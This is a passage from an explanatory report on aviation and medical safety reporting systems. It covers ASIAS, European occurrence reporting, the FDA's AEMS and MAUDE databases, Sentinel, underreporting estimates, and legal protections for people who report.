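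ASIAS introduced one of these results, benchmarks, in 2010. In a hypothetical example, an airline's aircraft get a terrain warning on 12 of every 1,000 approaches to a certain airport. If the benchmark is 4 per 1,000, the airline should look at its own training and procedures. If the benchmark is also 12, most airlines have the problem, and the likelier cause is the approach route or the warning system. The airline couldn't tell these cases apart using only its own data.

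The programme's first study examined terrain warnings. Pilots were getting warnings they considered wrong or overcautious, and might have learned to ignore real ones. Analysts combined several kinds of data to find out why the warnings went off when aircraft were not in danger, according to McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, a history on MITRE's website. In response, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team adopted three voluntary safety measures. In 2014 it adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, with no earlier accident or incident to prompt them.

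At first, analysts could not routinely link different records of the same flight. Members agreed to allow linking in 2015, and a prototype was ready a year later. With linked data, an analyst can read a pilot's complaint about a strange landing signal alongside the aircraft's recorded path, its radar track and the weather. According to ASIAS, linked data made possible a 2021 study of abnormal signals from instrument landing systems, the radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway, which could not have been done without it. The FAA then published a safety alert on the subject.

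ASIAS says it began with seven airlines in 2007 and now has agreements with over 220 operators. However, McCollum quotes the programme's manager at MITRE as saying it started with four, and a federal audit, *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013), counted 11 original members. The sources may use different dates or definitions of membership.

The number of members is a poor guide to how much flying the data cover. In 2013, the programme's 44 airlines accounted for 95% of US airline operations. By September 2020, according to HSToday, the programme had 41 airlines but covered 99%. The number of airlines may have fallen because some merged. Most of the other members are business aircraft operators, flying schools and similar organisations, which could join from 2013, and helicopter operators, which could join from 2020.

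The technology has changed more slowly. The FAA wrote its *Report on Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing* (2020) in response to a congressional committee that had told it to speed up data linking and work on a new architecture. In 2025 ASIAS began developing and introducing a modernised system. The FAA wants this system to predict risks as well as detect existing ones, which auditors said in 2013 was still several years away.

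The FAA also uses the name ASIAS for a public website where anyone can search several government safety databases, including ASRS, but not the airlines' confidential data.

### Europe's mandatory reports

ASRS and ASIAS both depend on voluntary contributions. In Europe, Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, makes many reports compulsory. Pilots, controllers, engineers, airport safety staff and ground handlers must report listed kinds of occurrence within 72 hours of learning about them. They normally report to their employer, which has another 72 hours to inform the national authority or EASA. Anyone can voluntarily report other events and hazards.

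The employer must also analyse what happened. If it finds an actual or potential risk, it has 30 days from the original report to send the authority its preliminary results and any planned action, and should normally send the final results within three months. The authority can demand more if the response is inadequate. ASRS has no comparable process because NASA can only ask others to act. But a European pilot usually has to tell her own employer about her mistake. The law limits who may see her name and bars it from the national database, but she has to trust her company to comply.

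National authorities must copy each report to the European Central Repository within 30 days of entering it in their own database. To keep the records compatible, they use common software, ECCAIRS, and a taxonomy that ICAO developed and EASA now maintains. A web-based version, ECCAIRS 2, became available in 2020. Countries outside the EU can use a basic version that ICAO hosts, usually for free, or pay EASA an annual fee to run a full national database, according to EASA's *European Coordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems (ECCAIRS) 2*.

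The European repository received over 350,000 reports in 2024, about three times as many as ASRS receives in a year. European law requires reports of many technical faults and ground-handling problems that an American might never send to NASA, so the higher count doesn't mean that European flying is more dangerous.

Access to the repository is narrower than access to the American narrative database. European regulators and accident investigators can search all of it, but an airline has to request information and explain why it is needed. The airline can get details about its own operations, but it usually receives information about other companies only in combined or anonymous form. The public sees annual summaries.

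The regulation's preamble also says that countries should not use the exchanged information to set benchmarks for safety performance, although benchmarking is one of ASIAS's main services. The restriction makes sense for reports, because an airline that encouraged its staff to report would compare badly with one that didn't. Recorded flight data have less of this problem. Europe now pools flight recordings with occurrence reports and other data in a separate programme, Data4Safety. Its early results include methods for detecting unstable approaches.

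### What reports and recordings can show

As with wildlife strikes, a rise in reports can mean more events or more reporting. For example, if 400 crews descend too early each year and the share who report it goes from 10% to 15%, the number of reports rises from 40 to 60 even though the number of early descents hasn't changed.

The volume of flying also affects the count. ASRS intake fell 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Dividing by the number of flights corrects for traffic, but not for people's willingness to report. The European repository received between 32 and 35 reports per 1,000 airport movements over four recent years. EASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026) treats a higher reporting rate as a sign of a healthier safety culture. The Swiss regulator, FOCA, attributes the growth in its reports since 2019 mainly to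 better reporting. Both agencies may well be right, but if authorities explained every increase this way, they could never learn from the number of reports that flying was becoming more dangerous.

ASRS narratives have further weaknesses as statistical data. Analysts choose which reports become full database records, so the records aren't a random sample even of the reports. The accounts are also unverified, and honest witnesses can be wrong. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements. It advises against using ASRS data for trends or distributions, but considers them very useful for finding hazards.

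A few good reports can be enough to show that a hazard exists. Two pilots who report being misled by the same chart have shown that it can mislead, however many others read it correctly. Narratives can also reveal a hazard that nobody had thought to measure, whereas FOQA software finds only events that someone has defined in advance.

Unlike narrative reports, flight recordings cover routine flights as well as those where something went wrong, so analysts can calculate how often an event happens and whether a new procedure has made it rarer. Analysts can also use recordings to estimate what share of events pilots report. If recordings showed 200 early descents at an airport and pilots reported 20 of them, the share would be 10%, and analysts could check whether it changed over time.

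If today's systems had existed in October 1974, recordings from the United flight would have shown the aircraft at 1,800 feet where the minimum was 3,400. Analysts could then have searched other airlines' flights and counted how many crews had made the same descent. But they could not have learned from the recordings why the crew flew so low. The captain told his airline that he had looked at the side view of the approach on his chart, seen 1,800 feet, and overlooked the higher minimum for the stretch before it.

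## Medicine's shared adverse event reports and linked records

Like aviation, health care collects both reports of things that went wrong and records of routine activity. Patients, clinicians and manufacturers report suspected harm from drugs and devices to a regulator such as the FDA. Specialists call these spontaneous reports, even when the law requires a manufacturer to send them, because each one starts with someone happening to suspect that a product caused harm. Hospitals also send confidential reports of errors and near misses to patient safety organisations, which study them and have no power to punish anyone. The routine records are insurance claims and electronic health records, which analysts link to follow what happened to each patient after a treatment.

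These sources reveal different problems. If a new drug causes a kind of liver failure so unusual that doctors suspect the drug at once, a few spontaneous reports can be enough to reveal the problem. If nurses on busy wards keep giving drugs to the wrong patient, a patient safety organisation may hear about it, but the regulator may never do so, because no product is at fault. If a drug raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 10 in 1,000 to 13 in 1,000, doctors will hardly notice, because some of their patients would have had heart attacks anyway. Analysts can find that kind of harm only by comparing the records of large groups of patients.

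### The FDA's merged reporting system

The FDA receives about 6 million adverse event reports a year. Until 2026 it processed them in seven databases, which together cost about $37 million a year to run, according to the FDA. One covered drugs, another covered vaccines, and a third, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), covered medical devices. The other four were for animal drugs, animal food, human food and tobacco products.

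On 11 March 2026, the agency began merging them into the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). It expects to save about $120 million over five years, or almost two-thirds of the old running costs.

The public can now search reports on several kinds of product in one place, and the FDA says it publishes them in real time instead of quarterly. Otherwise, little changed for users at launch. The new dashboard looked almost identical to the old drug dashboard, apart from tabs for choosing drugs, cosmetics or vaccines, according to Mondaq's *FDA in Flux* (2026). Researchers who download the drug data in bulk still get quarterly files, and the FDA posted the one for January to March on 28 April. Anyone can still request an individual case report under the Freedom of Information Act. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that manufacturers' reporting duties also stayed the same.

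Accounts of the merger disagree about whether VAERS, the vaccine database, is still operating. *FDA AEMS*, a guide by the law firm Reed Smith, says VAERS shut down immediately. Mondaq says it remains in operation, which fits the FDA's statement that it runs VAERS jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and will display the data in AEMS.

The FDA planned to replace MAUDE with AEMS by the end of May 2026, and Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026), writing for a regulatory consultancy, still expected this on 7 May. MAUDE was probably still in use after that deadline, although device reports may have been appearing in both systems by then. On 18 August, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) described MAUDE as "updated monthly", and in October, UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late* described the move to AEMS as still under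 way. An industry guide by Chen (2026), dated 4 June, calls AEMS the main public source of device reports, but it may only be restating the plan.

### Raw counts without a denominator

The FDA warns that AEMS contains duplicate and unverified reports, that a report doesn't prove the product caused the harm, and that nobody can use the reports to calculate how often an event occurs. For example, if one drug has 500 reports and 5 million users, and another has 100 reports and 50,000 users, the second has 20 times as many reports per user, but the dashboard shows only that the first has five times as many reports in total.

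Reports of device complications also don't show how common those complications are. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* examined MAUDE reports on a treatment for high blood pressure that destroys nerves around the arteries to the kidneys. Problems with blood vessels and with the devices themselves dominated the reports. But MAUDE doesn't include the number of procedures, so the researchers couldn't calculate a complication rate or say which maker's device was safer.

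*The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard*, an opinion article in The Scientist, criticises the FDA for launching AEMS without a public comment period and without enough help for people who don't know the limits of its data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, anti-vaccine groups cited raw counts of deaths in VAERS as proof that vaccines had killed thousands. In an August 2022 national survey, only about one in four American adults understood that VAERS reports are unverified and that a death after vaccination may have nothing to do with the vaccine. VAERS already carried warnings, so the FDA's disclaimers on AEMS may not prevent the same mistake.

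Real-time publication could help analysts and manufacturers notice a dangerous product sooner. Mondaq is concerned that publishing reports without an initial review could give a misleading impression of a product's risks and discourage patients from using a helpful treatment. Reports in the old databases were also unverified, so the quarterly delay did not guarantee their accuracy. But press coverage of a drug tends to produce a burst of reports, and these can now appear on the dashboard while the coverage continues.

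Researchers partly work around the missing denominator with disproportionality analysis, which compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a certain harm with the same share for other drugs. For example, if 20 of a drug's 200 reports mention liver injury (10%) and the share for all other drugs is 2%, the ratio is 5. A ratio that high is only a reason to investigate, because publicity about liver injury could raise it without a single extra case. Duplicate reports can also distort it. If ten of the 20 reports are copies, the share falls to 10 out of 190, or about 5.3%, and the ratio to 2.6. AEMS doesn't calculate these ratios, so researchers have to remove the duplicates and do the calculation themselves.

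### Manufacturers' summary reports

Manufacturers send more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. They must report an event within 30 days of learning of it, or within five working days for certain high-risk events. The FDA also gets reports directly from hospitals and clinics, including more than 300 in MedSun, a network it has run since 2002 (FDA, 2026).

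For about 20 years, the FDA let some manufacturers keep many of their reports out of MAUDE. Under the alternative summary reporting programme, they sent the agency private quarterly spreadsheets of well-known problems with particular devices. Medical Device Network counts 108 such exemptions. The programme was meant to reduce paperwork, but it grew very large. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* revealed in 2019 that manufacturers had used it to report more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017 alone. Doctors who relied on the public database would have found 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the private one had nearly 10,000.

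The FDA closed the programme in 2019 and released its reports from the previous two decades, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*. The release contained about 6 million reports. Afterwards, manufacturers' applications for new devices included stronger safety features, according to research described in UCLA Anderson Review's *How Medical Device Makers Reacted to Publication of a Once-Secret Database*. Publication may have pushed companies to improve their products, though press coverage and tougher questions from the FDA could have had the same effect.

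Summary reporting continued in other forms. Medical Device Developments' *Learn from failure* explains that manufacturers can still summarise less serious malfunctions every quarter, but that these summaries are public and can't include deaths or serious injuries. The FDA has also continued to grant exemptions that it never made public, according to Kenner's *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (2026).

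HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study that Alyssa Zhou of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues published in *The BMJ* in October 2026. The study covered every adverse event summary report that manufacturers filed in MAUDE from July 2019 to June 2025. The 6,308 reports contained 159,503 adverse events, 91% of which involved devices in the highest risk class. The number of summary reports rose from 808 in 2020 to 1,757 in 2024.

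Many of the reports would be hard to use. In 57%, the manufacturer recorded an adverse event without identifying a problem with the device or its use, and in 38% it chose "insufficient information" as the device problem. In 694 reports, manufacturers ticked "no" in the field for whether the report was a summary. In 423, they gave the number of events as one although there were more. Adding up that field would miss 11,902 events, an average of 28 for each of these reports.

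The 57% figure does not by itself show that manufacturers concealed anything, because a patient can have a complication even when the device worked properly, and an investigation sometimes finds no cause. The errors in the event counts are harder to excuse, because a manufacturer that bundles 28 events knows that more than one occurred.

Manufacturers also filed 55% of the summaries after the 30-day deadline. The format may cause part of the delay, since a company that collects events for a whole quarter before reporting them will report the earliest ones late. Individual reports are on time more often. In an earlier *BMJ* study of more than 4 million manufacturer reports, published in March 2025, researchers could confirm that about 71% arrived within 30 days. Most of the rest were late or lacked a usable date.

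The 159,503 events in current summary reports amount to about 27,000 a year, compared with more than 480,000 in 2017 under the old programme. The public can now see the reports, but those that don't describe the problem are of little help to a surgeon choosing between devices. Zhou and colleagues studied only what manufacturers filed, so they couldn't determine how many events went unreported or whether a poor report ever delayed a recall.

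### Confidential reports to patient safety organisations

Most medical errors involve no faulty product, so few of them reach the FDA. A surgeon may operate on the wrong knee, or a worrying test result may sit unread for a month. American hospitals can report such events to patient safety organisations, which Congress created through the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospital groups and professional societies run some of these organisations, and independent bodies such as ECRI run others. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the federal health department, certifies them. Federal law prevents most of the material that hospitals send them from being used in court.

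A patient safety organisation can notice a pattern that its members can't see individually. In an invented example, a nurse connects a feeding tube to a line that leads into a vein, and a colleague notices in time. The hospital has never had such a case, so it treats the error as one nurse's slip. If the patient safety organisation has nine similar reports from its 200 other hospitals, all involving the same connector, it can warn everyone about it. United Airlines made the same misjudgement about an error by its own crew before the Flight 514 crash.

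The patient safety organisations can contribute to a national repository, the Network of Patient Safety Databases, by sending their records in a standard format to a privacy centre that works for AHRQ. The centre removes details that could identify patients, staff or hospitals, then passes the records to the network. AHRQ opened the network's public dashboards in 2019, 14 years after the law. They show combined figures, such as those on falls and medication errors, but not the narratives.

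Participation is voluntary at both stages, so the repository is incomplete. The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of these hospitals found the arrangement valuable, but difficulties with the standard format had slowed the growth of the national database. A hospital can therefore get useful advice from its patient safety organisation about an event that never reaches the national repository. As with ASRS records, analysts can't use the national figures to estimate how common an error is.

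### England's national system and its replacement

England collects adverse event reports centrally. Its National Reporting and Learning System began in 2003 and eventually received more than 2 million reports a year. Staff normally entered incidents in their hospital's software, and the hospital later uploaded the reports in batches. Clinicians on the national team read the reports of deaths and severe harm and could search the rest for similar events.

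In 2021, the National Health Service (NHS) started to replace this system with Learn from Patient Safety Events, and it closed the old one in June 2024. Reports now go to the national database when staff record them, instead of in batches. General practices, dentists and pharmacies can report through a website, which matters because the old system's reports came mostly from hospitals. Staff can also record a risk that hasn't yet led to an incident, or an example of care that went well. They grade physical and psychological harm separately instead of on the old system's single scale.

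These changes make the data richer but break the historical series. More reports from general practice would raise the total, and a separate grade for psychological harm changes which events count as harmful. NHS England paused its regular statistics on incident reports during the move. To compare 2019 with 2025, an analyst has to find events that both systems recorded in the same way, as the FAA did when it re-estimated its older runway incursions.

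### How many events nobody reports

The Scientist says that only about 10% of adverse events are reported, but gives no method for the figure. Other estimates have stated methods, but they measure different things.

In the United States, hospitals' own incident reporting systems captured an estimated 14% of the harmful events among Medicare patients in hospital in October 2008. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry* credits this 2012 figure to the Government Accountability Office, but it comes from the health department's inspector general. Doctors reviewed the medical records of a sample of patients to identify harm, and investigators then asked the hospitals whether their systems contained each event. Hospitals said that staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable. Fear of punishment can't explain those cases, so stronger confidentiality wouldn't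 have helped much. The estimate covers only hospitals' own systems, and an even smaller share would have reached a national repository.

A 2007 study of one English hospital by Sari and colleagues in *The BMJ* went further by examining what each method missed. Reviewers read the case notes for 1,006 admissions and compared the incidents they found with the hospital's incident reports. The review alone found 270 incidents, the reports alone contained 21, and 33 were in both. The reports therefore included 54 of the 324 known incidents, or 17%. Coverage was much lower for incidents that harmed patients. The review found 110 admissions with harm, and the hospital had a report for only six of them.

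Some incidents probably escaped both methods. If the two methods work independently, the reviewers should have found about the same share of all incidents as they did of reported ones, which was 33 of 54, or 61%. They found 303, so the total would be about 496 (303 ÷ 0.61), of which staff reported only 11%. But the methods probably aren't independent, because a serious incident is more likely both to prompt a report and to leave traces in the notes. That would make the true total higher than 496.

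In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects from 12 countries. These studies typically looked for side effects intensively in a group of patients, then checked how many had been reported to the regulator or another reporting system. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. The figure was 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

The share of adverse events that people report varies with the severity of the harm, the age of the product and the amount of publicity, so two drugs with equal report counts can have very different numbers of real cases. Multiplying a raw count by a fixed number, such as ten or twenty, is therefore the wrong way to correct it.

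### Querying health records through Sentinel

The FDA's Sentinel system avoids this problem because nobody has to suspect a drug or write a report. A 2007 law required the FDA to build a system for monitoring drugs through routine health data, and a pilot called Mini-Sentinel began two years later. Sentinel's main data come from insurers' claims. Pharmacies normally bill the insurer when a patient collects a prescription, and hospitals do the same when a patient is treated, whether or not anyone connects the drug with the hospital visit.

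The insurers and health systems that take part keep their own data. Each converts a copy into the same set of tables, called a common data model, with separate tables for periods of insurance, prescriptions, diagnoses and so on. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre writes one program and sends it to all the partners. They run it on their own computers and return mainly totals, which the centre combines. The FDA can therefore study many millions of patients without collecting their full records in one place.

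The tables supply the denominator that spontaneous reports lack. Suppose a patient starts a blood thinner on a 30-day prescription and goes to hospital with bleeding after 20 days. She contributes 20 days at risk and one event. Another patient takes the drug for 90 days without bleeding and contributes 90 days and no event. Together they contribute one event in 110 days. The program adds up the days and events for everyone who took the drug, then does the same for a comparison drug.

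The FDA used Mini-Sentinel like this for dabigatran, a blood thinner that it approved in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. After the approval, it received many reports of serious and fatal bleeding, far more than for warfarin. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they may have felt less need to report it. The FDA therefore asked how often new users of each drug went to hospital with bleeding between October 2010 and the end of 2011:

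| Bleeding events per 100,000 days at risk | Dabigatran | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| In the stomach or intestines | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Inside the skull | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The query gave the opposite impression from the reports. It strongly suggested that the large number of reports reflected attention to a new drug, but it did not prove that dabigatran was safer, because the analysts hadn't adjusted for differences between the patients. If doctors gave the new drug mainly to younger and healthier people, those patients would have bled less on either drug.

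A later FDA study used the Medicare records of about 134,000 patients aged 65 or over and did adjust for such differences. Bleeding inside the skull was again much less common with dabigatran, by about two-thirds, but serious bleeding in the stomach or intestines was 28% more common. The patients in this study were older, which may explain part of the disagreement. Linked records provide the denominator needed for a comparison, but a crude rate can still mislead if the groups of patients differ.

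Sentinel has other limitations. Claims data can omit harm that never leads to medical care, drugs bought without a prescription, and details such as smoking. Analysts also usually have to decide which harm to look for before they write a query, and they often get the idea from spontaneous reports, as they did with dabigatran.

Linked records could be especially valuable for medical devices, because regulators can't easily predict which ones will fail. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade later had serious recalls, and that researchers found no major consistent features that distinguished the recalled devices. An editorial quoted in *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (BMJ Group, 2025) calls active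 surveillance through routine health data essential.

But a claim for an implanted device, such as a pacemaker, usually doesn't identify the model. Analysts can count patients with pacemakers, but not those who received the model that appears in a group of MAUDE reports. In an editorial on the October 2026 study, Koji Todaka of Kyushu University Hospital proposed standardised device identification and clear links between reports and registries, which are databases that follow patients with a particular device or disease.

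## Legal protection and confidentiality for those who report

Sentinel receives insurance claims whether or not anyone suspects harm, but most other repositories depend on people who choose to report, often about their own mistakes. A controller who reports that she cleared an aircraft to land on an occupied runway could lose her job or face prosecution or press coverage. Lawmakers and stewards can reduce these risks in several ways. Each protects against different things, though people often call all of them "confidentiality".

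### Four kinds of protection

Anonymity means that nobody, including the steward, knows who reported. United Airlines offered anonymity to crews in the programme it started in 1974. But analysts can't ask an anonymous reporter what she meant, and she can't prove later that she came forward.

Confidentiality means that the steward knows the reporter's name but doesn't share it. ASRS reports start out confidential and become practically anonymous once NASA returns the strip with the reporter's name.

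Immunity from discipline means that a regulator or employer agrees not to punish the person who reports. For example, the FAA usually waives the penalty for a pilot who broke a rule and reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

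The law may require an agency to withhold a report from the public, or a court to exclude it as evidence. These protections cover only the report, so the person who made it can still face punishment if the same facts come out another way.

The main systems normally know who reported, at least at first, so they rely on the other three protections:

| System | Who knows the reporter's name | Protection from punishment | Public release or use in court |
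|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA, until it finishes its analysis | The FAA waives most penalties for unintentional violations | NASA publishes some records without names; the FAA can't use reports to impose penalties |
| Danish reports under the 2001 law | The regulator | No prosecution based on the report | No public access to reports; anonymised annual summaries |
| European occurrence reports | Usually the employer's safety staff | Covers honest mistakes, but not wilful misconduct or gross disregard of an obvious risk | Authorities may not use reports to assign blame or liability |
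| US controllers' reports | Programme staff | No discipline for most reports | The FAA refuses public requests |
| Submissions to the US Aviation Safety Team | The team and the FAA | None | The FAA refuses public requests |
| Reports to patient safety organisations | The hospital and usually the organisation | Covers the act of reporting, but not the error | Privileged in most court cases |

### Why protection might increase safety

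The argument for legally protecting people who report hazards has four premises: the people closest to a hazard know most about it, they stay silent if a report could harm them, a credible legal promise of protection makes them willing to report, and the safety gained outweighs the accountability lost.

The first premise is mostly right about single events. Many of the reports that American controllers file describe problems that no rule requires them to report, so the FAA might not otherwise hear of them. But people on the front line often can't see a pattern. Danish analysts found that runway incursions mainly involved leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout, while each pilot knew only about his own error. Helicopter operators near Reagan National Airport were unaware even of their own near misses.

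There is good evidence that fear stops some people from reporting. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to stop because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly at fault but did not punish them. The journalist Moxon wrote that controllers' incident reports then fell by 50%, and quoted the head of the Dutch air traffic control service as saying that it was still suffering from the effect. Moxon's article gives no counts, so the original number could have been small. But the fall suggests that a prosecution can discourage reporting even when nobody is punished.

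Fear is only one reason people don't report. Staff in American hospitals, for instance, often didn't think a harmful event was reportable. FlightGlobal quotes an official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, who believed that more than ten incidents probably went unreported for each one that a controller reported. Even if he was right, his estimate doesn't show how many of those controllers were afraid to report.

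### Reporting before and after the law changed

Denmark removed protection and later restored it. In 1997, its aviation regulator had to reveal the contents of occurrence reports under the freedom-of-information act. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors, the number of reports had fallen by 1998 to half its 1996 level. Reporting was voluntary throughout, so a change in the duty to report can't explain the fall. But accident investigators also stopped giving the regulator supplementary information, which could have affected the count.

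A Danish law that took effect in August 2001 made reporting compulsory, banned the authorities from disclosing reports, and prevented prosecution on the basis of a report. It also made breaching confidentiality an offence, as SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains. Over the next two years, reports of operational events, mostly from pilots, rose by more than 75%, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark presented at a conference.

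Reporting by controllers changed far more. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, said the company received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The regulator's figures are consistent with this. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and about 24% (roughly 870) concerned air traffic control.

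Legal protection doesn't account for the whole increase. Denmark made reporting compulsory on the same day that it gave legal protection to people who reported, and it also introduced a separate category for air traffic reports. The regulator says that many of these described a type of occurrence that nobody had previously reported. The 15 and the 980 therefore probably don't cover the same types of event, and the increase in reports of any given type was smaller.

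The increase in pilots' reports may also have been largely a recovery. If reporting stayed at half its 1996 level until 2001, a 75% rise would bring it to about 88% of that level. This comparison is rough because the older and newer counts may cover different kinds of report, but it suggests that Denmark may have mainly regained the trust it lost in 1997. Reporting then stayed fairly steady, averaging about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007.

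Air traffic safety reporting in the United States rose after the Air Traffic Safety Action Program began in 2008. The year before, a safety official in the controllers' union said that the FAA's air traffic organisation practised a "blame and punishment culture", while another speaker described the agency's safety culture as very strong (Paylor, 2007). The programme received over 73,000 reports from July 2008 to May 2014, or about 12,500 a year. The FAA says traditional reporting had covered perhaps a few hundred incidents a year. This comparison exaggerates the rise because it leaves out the reports that controllers were already sending to NASA, but reporting rose several times over even with those included.

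Controllers filed these 73,000 reports before the FAA formally exempted the programme's reports from public disclosure in *Technical Operations Safety Action Program (T-SAP) and Air Traffic Safety Action Program* (2014), so the exemption can't have caused the increase. Controllers may have expected the FAA to resist public requests anyway, but protection from discipline and an easy electronic form are more likely explanations. The best evidence that public disclosure discourages reporting is still the fall in Danish reporting between 1997 and 1998.

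### Part 193 and the 2026 order

The American exemption from disclosure rests on a federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 40123, and the FAA's rules for applying it, 14 CFR part 193. The FAA has to issue an order for each programme it wants to cover. As eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected* sets out, the agency must find that:

- people provide the information voluntarily;
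- it concerns safety or security;
- disclosure would discourage people from providing it;
- receiving it helps the FAA do its job; and
- withholding it is consistent with the FAA's responsibilities.

Once an order is in force, the FAA refuses Freedom of Information Act requests for the information. If someone subpoenas the information, the FAA asks the submitter whether they object. It releases the information only if the FAA and the submitter both agree or a court orders it to.

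Part 193 protects only the information that the FAA receives through the programme. For example, if an airline tells the US Aviation Safety Team that a cockpit display sometimes freezes, the FAA can't release that submission. But if an FAA inspector finds the same fault in the airline's maintenance records, part 193 doesn't protect the inspector's information.

The FAA proposed an order for the Aviation Safety Team in August 2025 and made it final on 28 October 2026. According to AVweb, the order protects safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information on whether members adopted recommended improvements. This protection can last indefinitely. The order doesn't replace other voluntary systems, such as ASRS.

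The proposal treated the Aerospace National Safety Issue Registry, the list of hazards that the team manages, as a separate category. It covered each issue's title, description, supporting data, users' comments and the submitter's identity until the team approved the issue for release as part of its safety promotion. The proposal's title also named the registry, but the title of the final order, linked in Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), names only the team. Registry entries probably still qualify because companies submit them through the team, but the new title doesn't make clear whether the FAA kept the registry as a separate category with the same conditions for release.

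The proposal set no comparable point for releasing information about the adoption of improvements. For example, if the team recommended new training and 30 of 40 airlines adopted it, the FAA could publish the total but couldn't name the ten that hadn't. The FAA may release combined information, or information with identifying details removed, to explain a policy change or communicate safety findings.

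The final order excludes information involving possible crimes, intentional falsification, reckless conduct, substance abuse and certain other misconduct. The FAA proposal also excluded deliberate violations and anything that would "generally demonstrate a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". That phrase is worryingly broad, because almost any honest mistake could be called a lack of care. A company that took it literally might withhold the kind of report the order is meant to encourage.

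The FAA argues that companies would hold issues back without protection, and also says that early submissions can be incomplete or unreliable. NATA (2025), an association of aviation businesses, supported the proposal and said it had seen the value of such data through its work on one of the safety teams. Neither says how many issues companies have withheld for lack of protection. The Danish and American figures mostly concern individuals, who fear losing their jobs or licences. Companies worry more about lawsuits, bad publicity and competitors, so they may respond differently. Airlines have shared data through ASIAS under strict confidentiality since 2007, but this doesn't show how many would have refused without it.

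Part 193 gives companies limited protection in court because it restricts only what government agencies may release. Someone suing an airline can still ask the airline for its records. In litigation over the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191, a federal court in Kentucky refused in 2008 to recognise a privilege for an airline's safety action programme reports.

### The privilege for hospital reports

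The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals stronger protection by restricting the courts as well as the government. It protects "patient safety work product", which includes reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation and sends to it. Parties to a lawsuit generally can't obtain this material or use it as evidence, even if state law would otherwise let them. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it in identifiable form can be fined. A narrow exception allows disclosure for a criminal case, but only after a judge examines the material in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime that can't reasonably be obtained elsewhere.

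The act's privilege doesn't cover medical records, bills and other original records, or information that exists separately from the hospital's system for reporting to the patient safety organisation. Sending the organisation a copy of that information doesn't make it privileged. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose, the hospital can keep its analysis for the patient safety organisation out of court, but it can't withhold the patient's chart, which records the dose.

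Incident reports are harder to classify because a hospital may need the same document for two purposes. Florida requires hospitals to keep records of adverse incidents, and in 2004 its voters amended the state constitution to add a right to see them. The family of Marie Charles, who suffered severe neurological injuries, used this right when they sued Southern Baptist Hospital. The hospital handed over some documents but withheld other incident reports, saying it had prepared them for its patient safety organisation.

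In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court ruled for the family. It held that the federal privilege doesn't cover adverse incident reports that state law requires hospitals to create or keep, and doesn't override the constitutional right to see them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the hospital's appeal. In 2016, the federal health department had similarly advised hospitals that a record made to meet an outside obligation is not privileged.

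The ruling partly answers the objection that companies will hide ordinary records by sending them to a protected repository. Part 193 similarly does not protect information that the FAA obtains in another way. The order on controllers' reports excludes information that controllers must already give the FAA, unless they have also reported it through the required channel.

Hospitals can reply that staff don't know in advance how a court will classify a document. A nurse who thinks a plaintiff's lawyer might read her report may write less or leave out her own part in the event. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing near-miss reports in Florida hospitals with those in other states before and after 2017. Near misses would be a better test than serious injuries, which hospitals have to record anyway. Hospitals can reduce the uncertainty by writing the required factual report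 separately from the analysis they send to the patient safety organisation.

### What secrecy costs

The most serious objection to protection is that it can hide a hazard from people who could avoid or remove it. The FDA's old summary reporting programme hid thousands of reports about surgical staplers from surgeons. That secrecy came from exemptions the FDA granted to manufacturers, not from a promise of confidentiality to individual staff, but the effect on surgeons was the same.

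As a safeguard, Part 193 allows the FAA to disclose protected information to correct a dangerous condition that nobody has fixed. But the FAA decides when to do so, and outsiders can't ask it to disclose a condition they don't know about.

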